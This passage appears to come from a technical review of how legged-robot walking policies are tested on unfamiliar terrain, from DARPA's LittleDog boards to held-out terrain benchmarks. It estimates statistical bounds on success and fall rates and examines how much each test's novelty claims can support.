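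Under the four degrees of novelty, the B boards were new instances of known classes, because every type of obstacle the robot had to cross on them also appeared on the A boards. A team that had practiced on a board with a gap, for example, faced another gap with its edges in different places.

Kolter and Ng found that performance on the A and B boards was "virtually identical", so the generalization gap was close to zero. The team had developed its software on the A boards for months, so if the software had relied on memorized footholds, it should have done noticeably worse on the B boards. The comparison is more convincing for speed than for success, because three crossings out of three on each of two boards could occur even if the true success rates were very different, while similar speeds are less likely to occur by chance.

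The small gap is weak evidence about other kinds of terrain, however, because DARPA's rules required the testers to tell the software which type of terrain lay ahead. Stanford's software used a small set of hand-written rules to choose between walking, trotting and a special maneuver, based on the terrain type and the height differences between the robot's legs. Kolter and Ng had early evidence that a learning algorithm could make this choice from a map of the nearby ground, but they did not use one in the official tests.

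CMU and USC also chose special behaviors based on the known terrain class. In USC's system, the user specified the strategy for each class. For gaps as long as the robot's legs, the software ran a slower planner that searched for a complete sequence of footsteps before the robot started, because choosing one good step at a time could leave it unable to continue. The highest steps and barriers and the widest gaps required a lunge, which USC calibrated for each robot. Other parts of the system, such as the component that moved the robot's body smoothly over its planned footholds, needed no special settings for different classes.

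The label matters because recognizing the kind of obstacle is part of crossing unfamiliar ground. Kolter and Ng write that the B boards required the robot to adapt to situations that "we could not simply hand-engineer". That is true of the footsteps, which the software had to plan for each new arrangement of rocks. But the team had engineered the choice of gait by hand, and the large speed gains on the gap and the barrier depended on that choice. On a board of an unannounced class, the rules would have had no suitable entry, and the robot might have trotted where it needed to walk. DARPA could have measured how much the label mattered by running the same software on the same boards with and without it.

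Two laboratory experiments tested more than new examples of a known class of terrain. In the first, the Stanford team taught its software which ground to prefer by having a person draw one complete route across a training board and correct 20 individual footsteps, which took about ten minutes. The test board was outside the training range at least in height, reaching 11.7 cm compared with 8.0 cm for the training board. The robot crossed the test board after this training but fell over when it used the same software without it. With the footstep corrections alone, it crossed but took a very roundabout route. The developers used only one test board, which they chose themselves.

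In the second experiment, at USC, the team laid wooden planks on the terrain without adding them to the map, and later added a seesaw that moved under the robot. The software handled planks up to 4 cm high without significant difficulty, and the seesaw posed no problem. Force sensors in the feet helped because they let the controller respond when a foot touched the ground earlier or later than planned. These runs tested how well the software tolerated errors in its information about the ground, which the official setup was designed to exclude.

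### What two or three crossings can support

DARPA ran each system three times per board, so the evidence from any one board is thin. With three successes in three runs, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is 37%. For at least two successes in three runs, the chance is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

where p is the true success rate. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.14, so a result of two out of three supports a lower bound of only 14%. The robot's record on the side slope is consistent with a system that fails there most of the time.

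The same formula shows that requiring two successes is lenient. A robot that completes 80% of its runs on every board has an 89.6% chance of passing any one board and a 0.896⁷, or about 46%, chance of passing all seven Phase II boards. DARPA had reasons to accept this, since it used the thresholds to decide who would receive further funding, not to certify a product.

Combining the six Phase III boards gives a stronger result, because Stanford's 18 successes in 18 runs support a lower bound of 85% on its average success rate across them. These successes do not measure how fast the robot crossed. For a claim about further boards, the sample size is six, and the lower bound on the share of boards that the robot would cross in all three runs drops to 61%. That figure is only a rough guide because DARPA chose the classes by hand.

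In the official results, a claim about one class of terrain, such as "the robot can cross log boards", rests on a single new board. Several hidden log boards would have supported a broader claim, but boards were expensive to make. The teams' practice results on their A boards provide only some of the missing evidence, because the teams had developed their software on those boards.

### Telling an unsolved board from an impossible one

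If every system fails on a board, the methods may not be good enough yet, or the robot's body may be incapable of the task. The second explanation is easy to believe for a robot as weak and short-legged as LittleDog. Testing more autonomous systems cannot settle which explanation is right, since they may all lack the same skill.

Kalakrishnan and colleagues explain that LittleDog could not safely walk over the tallest obstacles in USC's laboratory, steps and barriers 12 cm high, because its body clears the ground by only about 13 cm even with its legs fully stretched. The robot got over them by shifting its weight onto its hind feet and lunging, then resting its nose on the ground as a fifth support while it lifted its rear. A tester who had seen only walking gaits might have mistaken these obstacles for impossible ones and dropped them. Jackel and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the program's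 robots were already crossing terrain that had been completely impassable two years before.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, could in principle distinguish between the two explanations. If an operator could repeatedly get the robot across a board where every autonomous system had failed, the robot's legs and motors would be adequate, and the test designer could keep the board as a goal for later software. Without this demonstration, the designer might discard a useful test or let teams spend months on an impossible one.

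A failure by the operator would be much less informative, because a person who has to coordinate twelve joints can fail on a board that the robot is physically able to cross. Scientific American reports that DARPA thought one person could not manage a remote-controlled legged robot, and Larry Jackel, who had run the program, compared the task to driving a car with four steering wheels.

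## Simulation-trained robots outdoors and on a hidden competition course

LittleDog's testers had to build every piece of unfamiliar ground. When developers began to train walking policies entirely in simulation, unfamiliar ground became easy to find, because any real hillside was new to the policy. DARPA had people outside the teams choose LittleDog's test terrain and run the tests, but developers testing outdoors usually did both themselves and also decided which runs to publish.

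### Walking outdoors without terrain sensors

In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a policy that controlled the four-legged robot ANYmal using only joint and inertial sensors. The simulated ground was all rigid and included hills, slippery hills, fields of square steps up to 30 cm high, and stairs with steps up to 20 cm high. An automatic procedure favored terrains on which the policy made good progress between 50% and 90% of the time, so the terrain became more difficult as the policy improved.

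In training, a "teacher" policy first learned to walk using information that only a simulator can supply, such as the exact shape of the ground and the forces under each foot. A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions using the last two seconds of its own sensor readings. Only the student ran on the robot, and the team did not adjust it for different places.

Two of the authors took the robot to mountain trails, creeks, mud, snow, loose rubble and a damp forest. They do not report how they chose the sites or how many runs they made. In the forest, they compared the policy with an earlier, hand-designed ANYmal controller. The new policy averaged 0.45 meters per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while the older controller averaged 0.20 on both. The new policy averaged 0.25 in thick vegetation, where they give no figure for the older controller.

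These averages understate the difference because the team measured the older controller's speed only while it was walking successfully. That controller often failed when it met branches, vegetation or mud, and a person then set the robot back on its feet. The new policy never failed in these experiments, but a reader cannot calculate a failure rate without the number of runs or the distance covered.

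The indoor tests were better defined. The robot had ten seconds to cross a single step, and a trial counted as a success only if both its front and hind legs got over, so standing still in front of the step was as much a failure as falling. The team ran ten trials at each height. It also tested the robot with a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of the robot's weight, although the simulator had never included one. With the load, the policy could still cross steps up to 13.4 cm high, while the older controller could not cross any.

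### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used a cheaper robot, the 12 kg Unitree A1, and trained its walking policy only on rigid, uneven ground from a fractal generator. In simulation, the policy receives eight numbers that summarize 17 properties of the robot and its surroundings, including friction, load and motor strength. A real robot cannot measure these properties directly, so a second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement. For instance, if a leg moves less than the policy commanded, the robot may be carrying a load. The estimate is updated ten times a second, which lets the robot adjust its gait before it falls.

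Indoors, the team compared RMA with the manufacturer's controller and with a version of RMA that had no adaptation network. Each method normally had five trials per task, such as walking 180 cm over uneven foam or stepping down from a given height. RMA succeeded in every trial on the foam and in 80% of trials on a 15 cm step down. Five successes in five trials support a lower bound of only 55% on the success rate, and four successes support only 34%.

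When a method failed drastically, the team stopped after two trials to protect the robot and reported a failure. Stopping early is sensible with fragile hardware, but it leaves little evidence about the method, because a controller that succeeds 78% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing twice in a row.

The outdoor results include no comparison controller or trial counts. RMA succeeded in all trials on sand, mud, tall vegetation and a hiking trail, in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% when walking down stairs on a trail, though it had never trained on stairs. If the 70% is exact, the robot tried the stairs at least ten times, and seven successes in ten would support a lower bound of 39% on its success rate. Still, the reported failures on stairs make the perfect scores easier to believe, because they show that the team did not report only terrain where the robot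 always succeeded.

### Perceptive walking and an Alpine hike

A robot that cannot sense the ground ahead has to bump into a step before it lifts its foot higher. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a height map from laser scanners or depth cameras. Such maps are often wrong outdoors, where tall grass looks solid and snow can leave the map empty. The team corrupted the simulated maps during training so that the policy learned to rely on its joint sensors when their readings conflicted with the map.

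The training terrains covered more than the 2020 set: rough ground, boxes up to 25 cm high, other steps up to 40 cm, and four types of stairs. The team then tested the robot in alpine, forest, underground and urban places over several seasons, and reports no falls. The most informative test was a hike on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, along a 2.2 km loop with 120 meters of ascent and slopes of up to 38%. ANYmal reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with the hiking time of 35 minutes on the official sign. It finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with 76 minutes estimated by a hiking planner.

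Miki and colleagues write that the robot finished the hike without human help, apart from stops to reattach a shoe and change batteries. A strict count would include both stops as interventions, and the shoe was a hardware failure. The policy also needed a commanded speed and direction throughout, so the hike tested how the robot walked along a route but not whether the policy could find one.

The team compared the robot's time on the mountain with human hiking times, and compared its new policy with the 2020 policy in the laboratory. In the laboratory, the team placed steps 12 to 36.5 cm high in front of the robot and ran ten trials at each height, giving it five seconds to get over. The 2020 policy's success rate dropped at 20 cm, while the new policy was reliable up to 30.5 cm. Up to that height, most of the new policy's failures came from the robot moving sideways to avoid the step rather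 than falling. All of these heights were within the new policy's training range, so the comparison shows the benefit of seeing the step rather than an ability to handle new terrain.

### What a zero-shot claim rests on

To claim that a policy crossed mud zero-shot, developers need to show that the simulator contained no mud and that nobody retrained the policy before the test. A published list of training terrains helps readers check this. One uncut film of a crossing proves that the policy can cross mud. This evidence was enough for Lee and colleagues to refute the view that a robot could learn to walk through mud only if its simulator could model mud.

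A video doesn't show how often the policy succeeds. A team that records 20 crossings and publishes the best five will show five successes, whether the policy succeeded in all 20 or in only five. The choice of site can also hide failures, even if the team publishes every run, because developers know what their robot is bad at. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their policy would walk off a cliff if commanded to, but a video is unlikely to show this because a careful operator would keep an expensive robot away from cliffs.

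Developers can reply that they may choose a forest, but they do not place its roots or decide how wet each stone is. No team could have tuned a policy to each step ANYmal took on the Etzel, roughly 23,000 in 78 minutes if each leg stepped at the 2020 policy's base rate of 1.25 times a second. Outdoor terrain also combines difficulties that a test designer might have kept separate. On snowy stairs, for instance, Miki and colleagues' robot had slippery footholds and a map that showed the surface of the snow instead of the steps beneath.

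This is good evidence that the policy had not memorized its test. It is weaker evidence against selection bias, because all the footholds were on one trail that the team chose, and another mountain might have loose scree all the way up.

The hike is still stronger evidence than a set of short clips. Other people had rated the trail's difficulty and estimated its walking time before the experiment, and the robot had to complete the whole loop, including any parts its developers would have preferred to avoid. A team could strengthen such a test by announcing the route in advance and reporting every attempt.

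The distance also allows a rough calculation. Suppose a robot falls at random, on average λ times per kilometer. The chance that it covers d kilometers without a fall is

e^(−λd)

which is 5% when λ is about 3/d. A clean hike of 2.2 km therefore supports an upper bound of about 1.4 falls per kilometer, or one every 730 meters. To show with the same confidence that a robot falls less than once in 100 km, a team would need 300 km of similar ground without a fall.

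It's also hard to tell how new outdoor conditions were to these policies. Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to read out what their policy had inferred about its surroundings. When the robot pushed through vegetation, this network detected a force opposing the robot's motion. The simulator had no plants, but it pushed the robot at random during training. Because the policy had only joint and inertial sensors, a bush may have produced readings similar to those from these pushes. Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet, but they also describe their real-world test setups as outside the training distribution. Both can be true, since a surface can be made of a new material and still affect the legs in a way the policy has already experienced.

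Miki and colleagues designed their simulated map errors to imitate failures they had often seen in the field, including the false heights that vegetation and deep snow produce. This is good engineering, and the particular trail on the Etzel may still have been new to the robot. But the developers' experience with snow had already influenced the training, even though the simulator never contained any.

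### A course the teams could not see

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge tested some of the same policies on terrain that their developers had not chosen. In this three-year competition, teams sent robots into underground spaces to search for objects. In an earlier round in February 2020, the policy from Lee and colleagues controlled two ANYmal robots in four 60-minute missions. The rules forbade physical help, and the policy had no failures. Four missions without a failure give a lower bound of 47% on the chance of completing a mission without one.

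The final took place in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, where DARPA built a course with tunnel, urban and cave sections. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes it from the winning team's point of view. Eight teams entered physical robots. Each had 60 minutes to find up to 40 objects, such as mannequins, backpacks, phones and gas-filled rooms, and could submit at most 45 reports. A report earned one point if it named the right type of object and placed it within 5 meters of its true position. Only one human supervisor could direct the robots during the run.

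DARPA took several steps to keep the course secret. The teams had two shorter preliminary runs on the days before the final, but DARPA changed the layout after each one. The teams could not use maps from earlier runs. For the final, DARPA added unannounced obstacles, including an opening that closed behind a robot and an object that fell from the ceiling. The teams ran one at a time, and DARPA kept those still waiting apart from those that had finished.

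The teams knew something about the course before the final. CERBERUS, for example, learned from the preliminary runs that the course began with a narrow tunnel, and concluded that launching drones from the entrance would be risky. As with LittleDog's turned and tilted boards, the teams could also learn what kind of ground to expect.

CERBERUS also prepared for the competition with 86 full days of testing at 15 mines, caves and urban sites in four countries, according to Tranzatto and colleagues. The team scheduled at least one underground test a month and changed locations to avoid fitting its system to a single site. The team chose these sites itself, but testing at many of them reduces the main weakness of a single hike.

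### How much of the score came from walking

CERBERUS and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, ahead of MARBLE with 18. CERBERUS won the tiebreak because it scored its last point with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61 scored its last with under 30 seconds left. All 23 of CERBERUS's points came from objects detected by its four ANYmals, which all used the walking policy from Miki and colleagues.

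| Robot | Time on the course | Share of that time in operation | Distance | Objects scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 | 57 min | 31% | 240 m | 8 |
| ANYmal 2 | 60 min | 69% | 687 m | 8 |
| ANYmal 3 | 47 min | 34% | 311 m | 1 |
| ANYmal 4 | 50 min | 58% | 500 m | 6 |

ANYmal 1 scored 3.3 objects per 100 meters and ANYmal 3 scored 0.3, although both robots walked in the same way. The difference was partly due to where the supervisor sent them. ANYmal 3 entered the cave section late, after ANYmal 2 had already explored there, and a second report of the same object scored no points.

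Other parts of the system also affected the result. The team had set its gas detectors to respond at half the concentration in DARPA's specification, and one robot sent 30 gas reports within five minutes. The supervisor had to sort through them while directing the other robots, and the team scored no points between minutes 15 and 33. The program that combined the robots' maps had trouble with a featureless entrance. The supervisor corrected the object type in two reports and found one object himself in a robot's camera images. The team used all 45 reports to earn its 23 points.

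Because the top two teams tied, any of these details could have decided the winner, so the ranking is weak evidence of whose robots walked best. CSIRO Data61 reached the same score with a mix of tracked robots, legged robots and drones. Unlike in LAGR, each team brought its own machines, and nobody ran a common walking controller on the course for comparison.

The distance covered without a fall is a more direct measure of walking. Miki and colleagues report that the four ANYmals covered over 1,700 meters in the final without falling, which supports an upper bound of about 1.7 falls per kilometer. That bound is no tighter than the one from the Etzel, but DARPA chose the ground this time. If the robots had a strong tendency to fall that didn't show up at the team's own outdoor sites, the hidden course would probably have exposed it.

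The robots still had some choice about where to step and which passages to enter. In the first preliminary run, the team set its navigation software to avoid dangerous routes even when a robot could probably have managed them, and used similar settings in the final. The clean record therefore covers only the parts of the course that these settings allowed.

A count of falls can also miss serious failures. In the first preliminary run, one ANYmal caught its foot in a railway track. As it tried to push forward, its motors drew too much current and the robot shut down, ending its run without a fall. Miki and colleagues name a leg stuck in a narrow hole as a situation their policy cannot handle, so the course exposed a known weakness. A measure of reliability should count every event that ends a run or needs a person's help, whether or not the robot stays upright.

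### A published course

A third approach is to give up secrecy and have everyone use the same course. Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues (2023), in *Barkour*, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, adapted the rules of dog agility contests. On an area of 5 by 5 meters, the robot starts on a table, weaves between poles, climbs over an A-shaped ramp, jumps across a half-meter board and finishes on a second table. The score for a run is

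1 − 0.1 × (obstacles failed or skipped) − 0.01 × (full seconds over the allotted time)

The allotted time is about 10.6 seconds, which is the course's nominal length of 18 meters divided by a target speed of 1.69 meters per second. A robot that completes every obstacle in 20.4 seconds is nine full seconds late and scores 0.91. Two small dogs finished in about 9 seconds and scored the maximum of 1.0, as would a robot that took 10 seconds.

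The formula penalizes failing an obstacle as much as finishing ten seconds late. A robot that needed 15 extra seconds to prepare for the jump would score higher by skipping it. An average score therefore may not show that a robot cannot manage a particular obstacle.

The main system built by Caluwaerts and colleagues used three specialist policies, for walking, climbing and jumping, and scored about 0.77 on average over 71 runs. The robot fell or tipped over in six runs, touched the jump board in 40 and completed every obstacle in 25. The team gives a success rate of 38% for the jump, which matches 25 successes in the 65 runs without a fall. Counting all 71 runs lowers the rate to 35%. Few papers on outdoor tests publish enough detail for a reader to notice such a difference.

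Any laboratory with 25 square meters of floor can repeat the test. The obstacles are the same every year, so scores don't need to be corrected for the difficulty of the course; LAGR used its baseline code to make that correction. Scores still depend on the robot's body as well as its policy. The rules allow a higher target speed for larger robots, but they don't adjust for stronger motors or for a narrower body, which would help between the poles.

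The drawback is that the course is no longer new to anyone. During development, the team made about 3,600 attempts on it, about 50 times the number of runs in the main evaluation. The team trained the climbing policy on slopes of 5 to 33 degrees, a range that includes the course's 30-degree ramp. The navigation program received the robot's exact position, followed waypoints that the developers had placed, and chose the specialist policy for each obstacle, much as LittleDog's software received a label for each board. The score is good evidence that the robot is agile on these obstacles and that its policies transferred successfully from simulation, but it doesn't show how the robot would perform on unfamiliar terrain.

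Caluwaerts and colleagues also trained a single policy to imitate the three specialists, without an input identifying the obstacle ahead. It averaged 0.73 over 19 runs on the standard course, slightly below the specialists. The team then moved the obstacles and supplied new waypoints, and the robot climbed the ramp from the opposite end and made the jump in a different place. This test was only partly novel, because the types of obstacle were familiar and the developers had designed the new layout themselves.

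The scoring rule would also work for a hidden layout, because it calculates the allotted time from the obstacles in the course. An organizer could publish the obstacle types and the rules, and reveal the layout only when the robots arrive. Scores from different layouts would be less comparable than scores from the same layout, since a tight turn before the jump makes the jump harder without changing its nominal length. A fixed baseline, as in LAGR, would help show how much the difficulty had changed.

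### Outdoor testing in 2025 and 2026

As training terrains become more varied, the same outdoor site becomes a less novel test. *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) trains nine skills in simulation, each on its own terrain. They include walking, climbing up and down, jumping, crouching, walking on stepping stones, crossing narrow beams and climbing piles of boulders. The method then combines the skills into one policy and trains it further.

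A boulder field would have been a new class of terrain for the 2020 policy, whose simulator had only hills, steps and stairs. Success on boulders is weaker evidence that a robot can handle terrain its developers did not foresee if its policy was trained on simulated boulder piles, because the field is then a new instance of a known class. The newer robot may still be more useful.

Field trials have become longer, and they reveal problems that ten-second trials cannot. In a study of long-distance outdoor navigation, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) used the Go2-W, a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. They trained the robot's policies, which used no terrain sensors, on simulated slopes, stairs and bumps. The rough-terrain policy could climb steps of up to 24 cm, which the team considered enough for a city. But on long drives the hip motors overheated with both this policy and the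 manufacturer's controller. The team therefore added a second policy for flat ground, which lifts the feet at regular intervals to spread the load between the joints.

At the Tsukuba Challenge 2025, a Japanese event for autonomous robots in public spaces, the robot covered a route of about 2.8 km with sidewalks, a park and stairs, and did not have to stop because of overheating. It located itself by matching laser scans to a map, so the run did not test navigation in an unknown place. The main difficulty was the length of the run, since a robot that passes every test on stairs and slopes can still break down after half an hour on ordinary pavement.

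Matsuzawa and colleagues also summarize an earlier urban trial, in which another robot on wheeled legs covered 8.3 km in total. People intervened for three reasons: the robot lost track of its position, its route planner failed because the surroundings had changed, or an operator stopped it as a precaution. The first two are failures of navigation rather than walking. Like the emergency stops in PerceptOR, the precautionary stops are harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether the robot would have coped without them. If a trial has no falls but many such stops, the operator may have prevented some falls.

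## Terrain types left out of training

Researchers can control novelty more closely by testing a policy on terrain types left out of its training than by testing a robot outdoors, where they can only estimate how much a hillside resembles the simulated ground. They usually run these held-out tests in simulation, where they can run thousands of trials and score trained and unseen terrain in the same way. The generalization gap then reflects only the change of terrain, because the policy never leaves the simulator.

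### How attention picks out footholds

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* with two robots, the four-legged ANYmal-D and the humanoid GR-1. They wanted one policy per robot that could cross many kinds of sparse terrain, such as stepping stones and beams, where most of the ground is unusable. Sparse terrain is hard to learn by trial and error because early attempts rarely land on a valid foothold.

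The policy receives a height map of 26 × 16 points around ANYmal-D, or 17 × 11 around GR-1, and processes it in three steps:

1. A small network describes each map point with 64 numbers: its three coordinates and 61 features of the ground around it.
2. Another network turns the robot's own state, including its joint angles and commanded velocity, into a list of 64 numbers called a query.
3. An attention module compares the query with the description of each point, gives better matches a larger weight, and adds up the descriptions in proportion to their weights.

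In the standard form of attention, the weight of point i and the resulting summary of the map are

w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

summary = Σ_i w_i v_i

where q is the query, k_i and v_i are two learned versions of the description of point i, and d is the length of q. The weights are positive and add up to 1. (The policy computes 16 such summaries in parallel, each from its own share of the numbers.) A final network converts the summaries and the robot's state into joint targets.

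The weights shift as the robot moves because the query depends on the robot's state. He and colleagues plotted the weights and found the largest ones around the next foothold, although nobody had labeled footholds during training. This could help on new terrain, since a flat patch large enough for a foot has a similar description on a stone and on a pallet. The team also trained three policies that encoded the map in other ways, and the attention module had a substantially higher success rate than all three on unseen terrains.

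### When unseen terrain becomes training terrain

In the first stage of training, the GR-1 policy practiced on stairs, pits, rough ground, pallets, gaps, beams and "grid stones", which are square stepping stones with random positions and heights. He et al. then tested it on pentagonal stones, stones in a single column, narrow pallets and consecutive gaps, and it crossed these too. The ANYmal-D policy trained on similar terrain, but without the beams, and it coped with pentagonal stones, rough hills, ring-shaped steps and beams.

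In the second stage, the team added all of these unseen types to the training terrains, along with errors in the height map. More varied training should produce a more capable policy, but these terrains could then no longer test how the policy handles unseen types. The zero-shot results therefore come from the first-stage policies, not the second-stage policies that ran on the physical robots. When the real GR-1 walked along a single column of stones, its policy had already trained on that type of terrain. The robot also got its height map from motion capture and a prepared model of the ground, much as LittleDog did.

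The second-stage policies were still tested on one new obstacle course, which combines several sparse terrains. Both robots completed it in 100% of simulated runs, which included disturbances and map errors. He and colleagues don't state the number of runs, so a reader can't calculate a lower bound on the success rate. The result also covers only one course, and the test wasn't blind, because the course comes from a 2023 paper that three of the six authors co-wrote.

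The team also compared its ANYmal-D policy with two other controllers. The new policy's success rate was 26.5% higher than that of DTC, which combines a footstep planner with a learned policy, and 77.3% higher than that of a learned controller for stepping stones and beams. The controllers had trained on the terrains used in this comparison, so the figures don't measure how well each one generalizes. On small stones and narrow beams, DTC succeeded less than 20% of the time, mainly because its planner rejects any surface below a minimum size.

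### Stretching the range of a known type

A researcher can avoid arguments about what counts as a new terrain type by keeping the training types and extending their dimensions. Castillo, Lodha and Hereid (2025) did this in *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* with a simulated Digit, a two-legged robot whose policy had trained on hills, slopes, stairs and fields of square steps. With the extended dimensions, the success rate stayed high on hills and square steps and fell slightly on slopes and stairs. The team attributes the decline partly to the limits of Digit's legs and flat feet.

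The paper describes extending the upper limits by 20%, but its list of parameters shows an increase of only 10% for most of them. The tallest stairs, for example, went from 25 to 27.5 cm. The lower limits also dropped, so the test included stairs as low as 2.5 cm, which were new to the policy but presumably easy.

Most of the test may have stayed inside the trained range. In training, the simulator drew stair heights from a bell curve with a mean of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, cut off at 5 and 25 cm. Suppose the test used the same curve with the wider limits and redrew any value outside them. About 87% of the test stairs would then have had a familiar height, and only 7% would have been taller than any in training. A policy that fell on all the taller stairs would lose at most 7 percentage points in its success rate. Testing only on stairs taller than 25 cm and reporting the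 success rate at each height would be more informative.

Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, tested a policy much further beyond its trained range. The policy trained on gaps of up to 0.55 meters, and in simulation the robot galloped across gaps of 0.8 meters, 45% wider. It also climbed stairs 60% higher than any in training, and a real robot crossed a 0.7-meter gap. The evidence is video without success rates, so it doesn't show how reliably the robot can do these things.

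### Leaving the footholds to a planner

In *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the policy never receives a map of the ground. A separate planner chooses a target for each foot, and the policy learns to place the foot within 10 cm of it. The planner uses simple rules to continue a fixed stepping pattern and move each target onto the nearest horizontal surface, away from edges. The policy trains with random targets on slopes, stairs and rough ground.

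The team then ran three sets of 500 simulated trials on five terrains. Two were staircases, and three were new to the policy:

- stones 80 cm wide with 5 cm gaps between them
- stones 35 cm wide with 20 cm gaps
- a beam 30 cm wide

A trial succeeded if the robot walked 5 meters without getting stuck or hitting the ground with its body. The policy succeeded about as often on the unseen terrains as on the stairs. A conventional policy trained on the same terrains failed completely on all three. After the team added stepping stones and beams to its training, the conventional policy still succeeded in only about 18% of trials on the widest stones and failed on the other two terrains. So a policy can train on a terrain type without learning to cross it.

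Atanassov and colleagues write that their design turns the task into "an in-distribution generalization problem". A foot target on a stepping stone is much like a foot target on a stair, so the policy's observations are familiar even though the terrain is new. The planner handles the new terrain, using hand-written rules and a map that has to be accurate. The result therefore supports a claim about the planner and the policy together. When the team also gave the policy a height map, so that it observed the unfamiliar terrain directly, it failed on the same unseen stones and beams.

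### Adding more training types

If policies generalize poorly because they have practiced on too few types, then more types should help. Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026), in *ViSiR-Parkour*, tested this on a simulated Unitree A2, a four-legged robot. Their full training set has 37 terrain types, plus courses that join different types together. They held out four types:

- irregular stepping stones, with uneven polygonal shapes and spacing
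- short beams that extend from alternating sides
- stacked pallets, with gaps between the boards
- stacked rings, with rounded tops and a hole in the middle

They also combined these four in pairs, with a gap or a change of height at the join.

The team trained three policies for 10,000 rounds each, on 9, 18 and 37 terrain types. Success on the unseen terrains rose with the number of training types. The policies trained on more types had less practice on each one, which makes the rise more convincing.

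It is less clear whether the improvement came from the number of training types or from their resemblance to the test types. Suppose each held-out type has one close relative among the 37, such as, perhaps, ordinary stepping stones for irregular ones. A random set of 9 types has a 24% chance (9/37) of including that relative, a set of 18 has a 49% chance, and the full set always includes it. A policy that could cross an unseen type only after practicing on its relative would therefore do better as the list grew, without learning anything general about walking. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training several policies on different sets of 18 types, some with the relative and some without it.

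These three policies received exact terrain information from the simulator. The version for the real robot uses cameras. Wang and colleagues trained it and three earlier methods (Extreme Parkour, START and Parkour in the Wild) on the same terrains, then compared them. Each method had 11,400 trials, three on each of 3,800 terrains.

| Method | Trained terrains | Unseen types | Unseen pairs | Unseen average | Gap (points) |
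|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSiR-Parkour | 87.3% | 66.9% | 38.3% | 52.6% | 34.7 |
| Parkour in the Wild | 64.8% | 31.1% | 20.0% | 25.6% | 39.2 |
| START | 54.8% | 26.6% | 11.5% | 19.1% | 35.7 |
| Extreme Parkour | 53.4% | 30.3% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 32.2 |

Extreme Parkour has the smallest generalization gap but crosses fewer than half as many unseen terrains as ViSiR-Parkour.

The policy probably scored low on pairs because of the transitions between the two terrain types. All courses were the same length, so a paired course contained about half as much of each type. If failures occurred evenly along a course, the success rate on pairs should be close to the 66.9% for single types. It was 38.3%, even though the policy had practiced many transitions between trained types. Testing one type at a time would not reveal this weakness.

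Wang and colleagues also used the four held-out terrain types to compare versions of their method with individual components changed or removed. If those results influenced the final design, the scores in the table are somewhat too favorable.

### Who decides that a type is new

Each team writes its own list of terrain types, and the lists differ. *Watch Your Step* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid robot on stepping stones, stairs, boxes, slopes, pits, and rough and flat ground. It counted gaps and pallets as unseen, although He and colleagues had used both as basic training terrain.

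| Terrain | He and colleagues (GR-1, first stage) | Atanassov and colleagues | Heyrman and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | Square: trained; pentagonal or in one column: unseen | Unseen | Trained | Ordinary: trained; irregular: unseen |
| Beams | Trained | Unseen | – | Balance beams: trained; short staggered beams: unseen |
| Gaps | Single: trained; consecutive: unseen | – | Unseen | Trained |
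| Pallets | Ordinary: trained; narrow: unseen | – | Unseen | Stacked: unseen |

Some of these distinctions are small. A pentagonal stone counts as new if the list has only square ones, but on a height map with points 10 cm apart, a stone 20 cm wide covers about four points whatever its shape. Of the four degrees of novelty, narrow pallets fit the second (a known class beyond its trained range) better than the third (a new class). Rings are a stronger example of a new class, since nothing on ANYmal-D's first list was curved.

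Heyrman and colleagues tested five terrain types that they counted as unseen: waves, tall thin obstacles, very rough ground, gaps and pallets. They trained the policy five times from different random starting points and ran 1,000 episodes per terrain each time. The robot covered 84.6% of the commanded distance on trained terrains and 83.1% on unseen ones, a gap of 1.5 points. But the rough ground had bumps of 5 to 15 cm, and training had already included bumps of up to 10 cm. The robot also covered slightly more of the distance on pallets (81.0%) than on the stepping stones it had trained on (80.2%). A small gap can mean that the policy generalizes well or that the test terrains were not very different from the training ones. The share of runs with a fall rose from 3.3% on trained terrains to 5.2% on unseen ones, so the choice of measure also matters.

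The design of this policy may also make unseen ground look familiar. It predicts where the next two steps will land and receives only a 35 cm square of the height map around each landing point. At that scale, the edge of a pallet looks much like the edge of a stone. To test the effect of irrelevant surroundings, the team put the robot in a narrow corridor with tall walls, which it had never encountered. On sparse floors, the policy covered 74.2% of the commanded distance, while a policy that received the whole map covered 42.7%. The walls stood beside the robot's path, so they changed the whole-map policy's observations more than they changed the task.

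An agreed measure of the distance between terrains would make these lists less arbitrary. One could be based on the network that Castillo and colleagues trained to compress a height map of 800 points into as few as 16 numbers. When they plotted the compressed maps, maps of the same terrain type clustered together. They built the network to make learning faster, but a tester could use it to compress a new terrain's height map and measure its distance from the nearest training example. A distance much larger than those between training examples of the same type would support calling the terrain new.

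This measure would have limits. The network trained on hills, slopes, steps and stairs, so it might compress a field of stepping stones into numbers that resemble those for square steps. A height map also contains nothing about friction or softness. Geometry alone doesn't determine difficulty either. On the pallets in Heyrman and colleagues' test, six methods with the same training terrains covered between 59.2% and 87.1% of the commanded distance. Publishing the measure would still help readers judge a claim that a terrain is novel, as long as the researchers calculated it before they knew the policy's score.

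### Searching for terrains that make a policy fail

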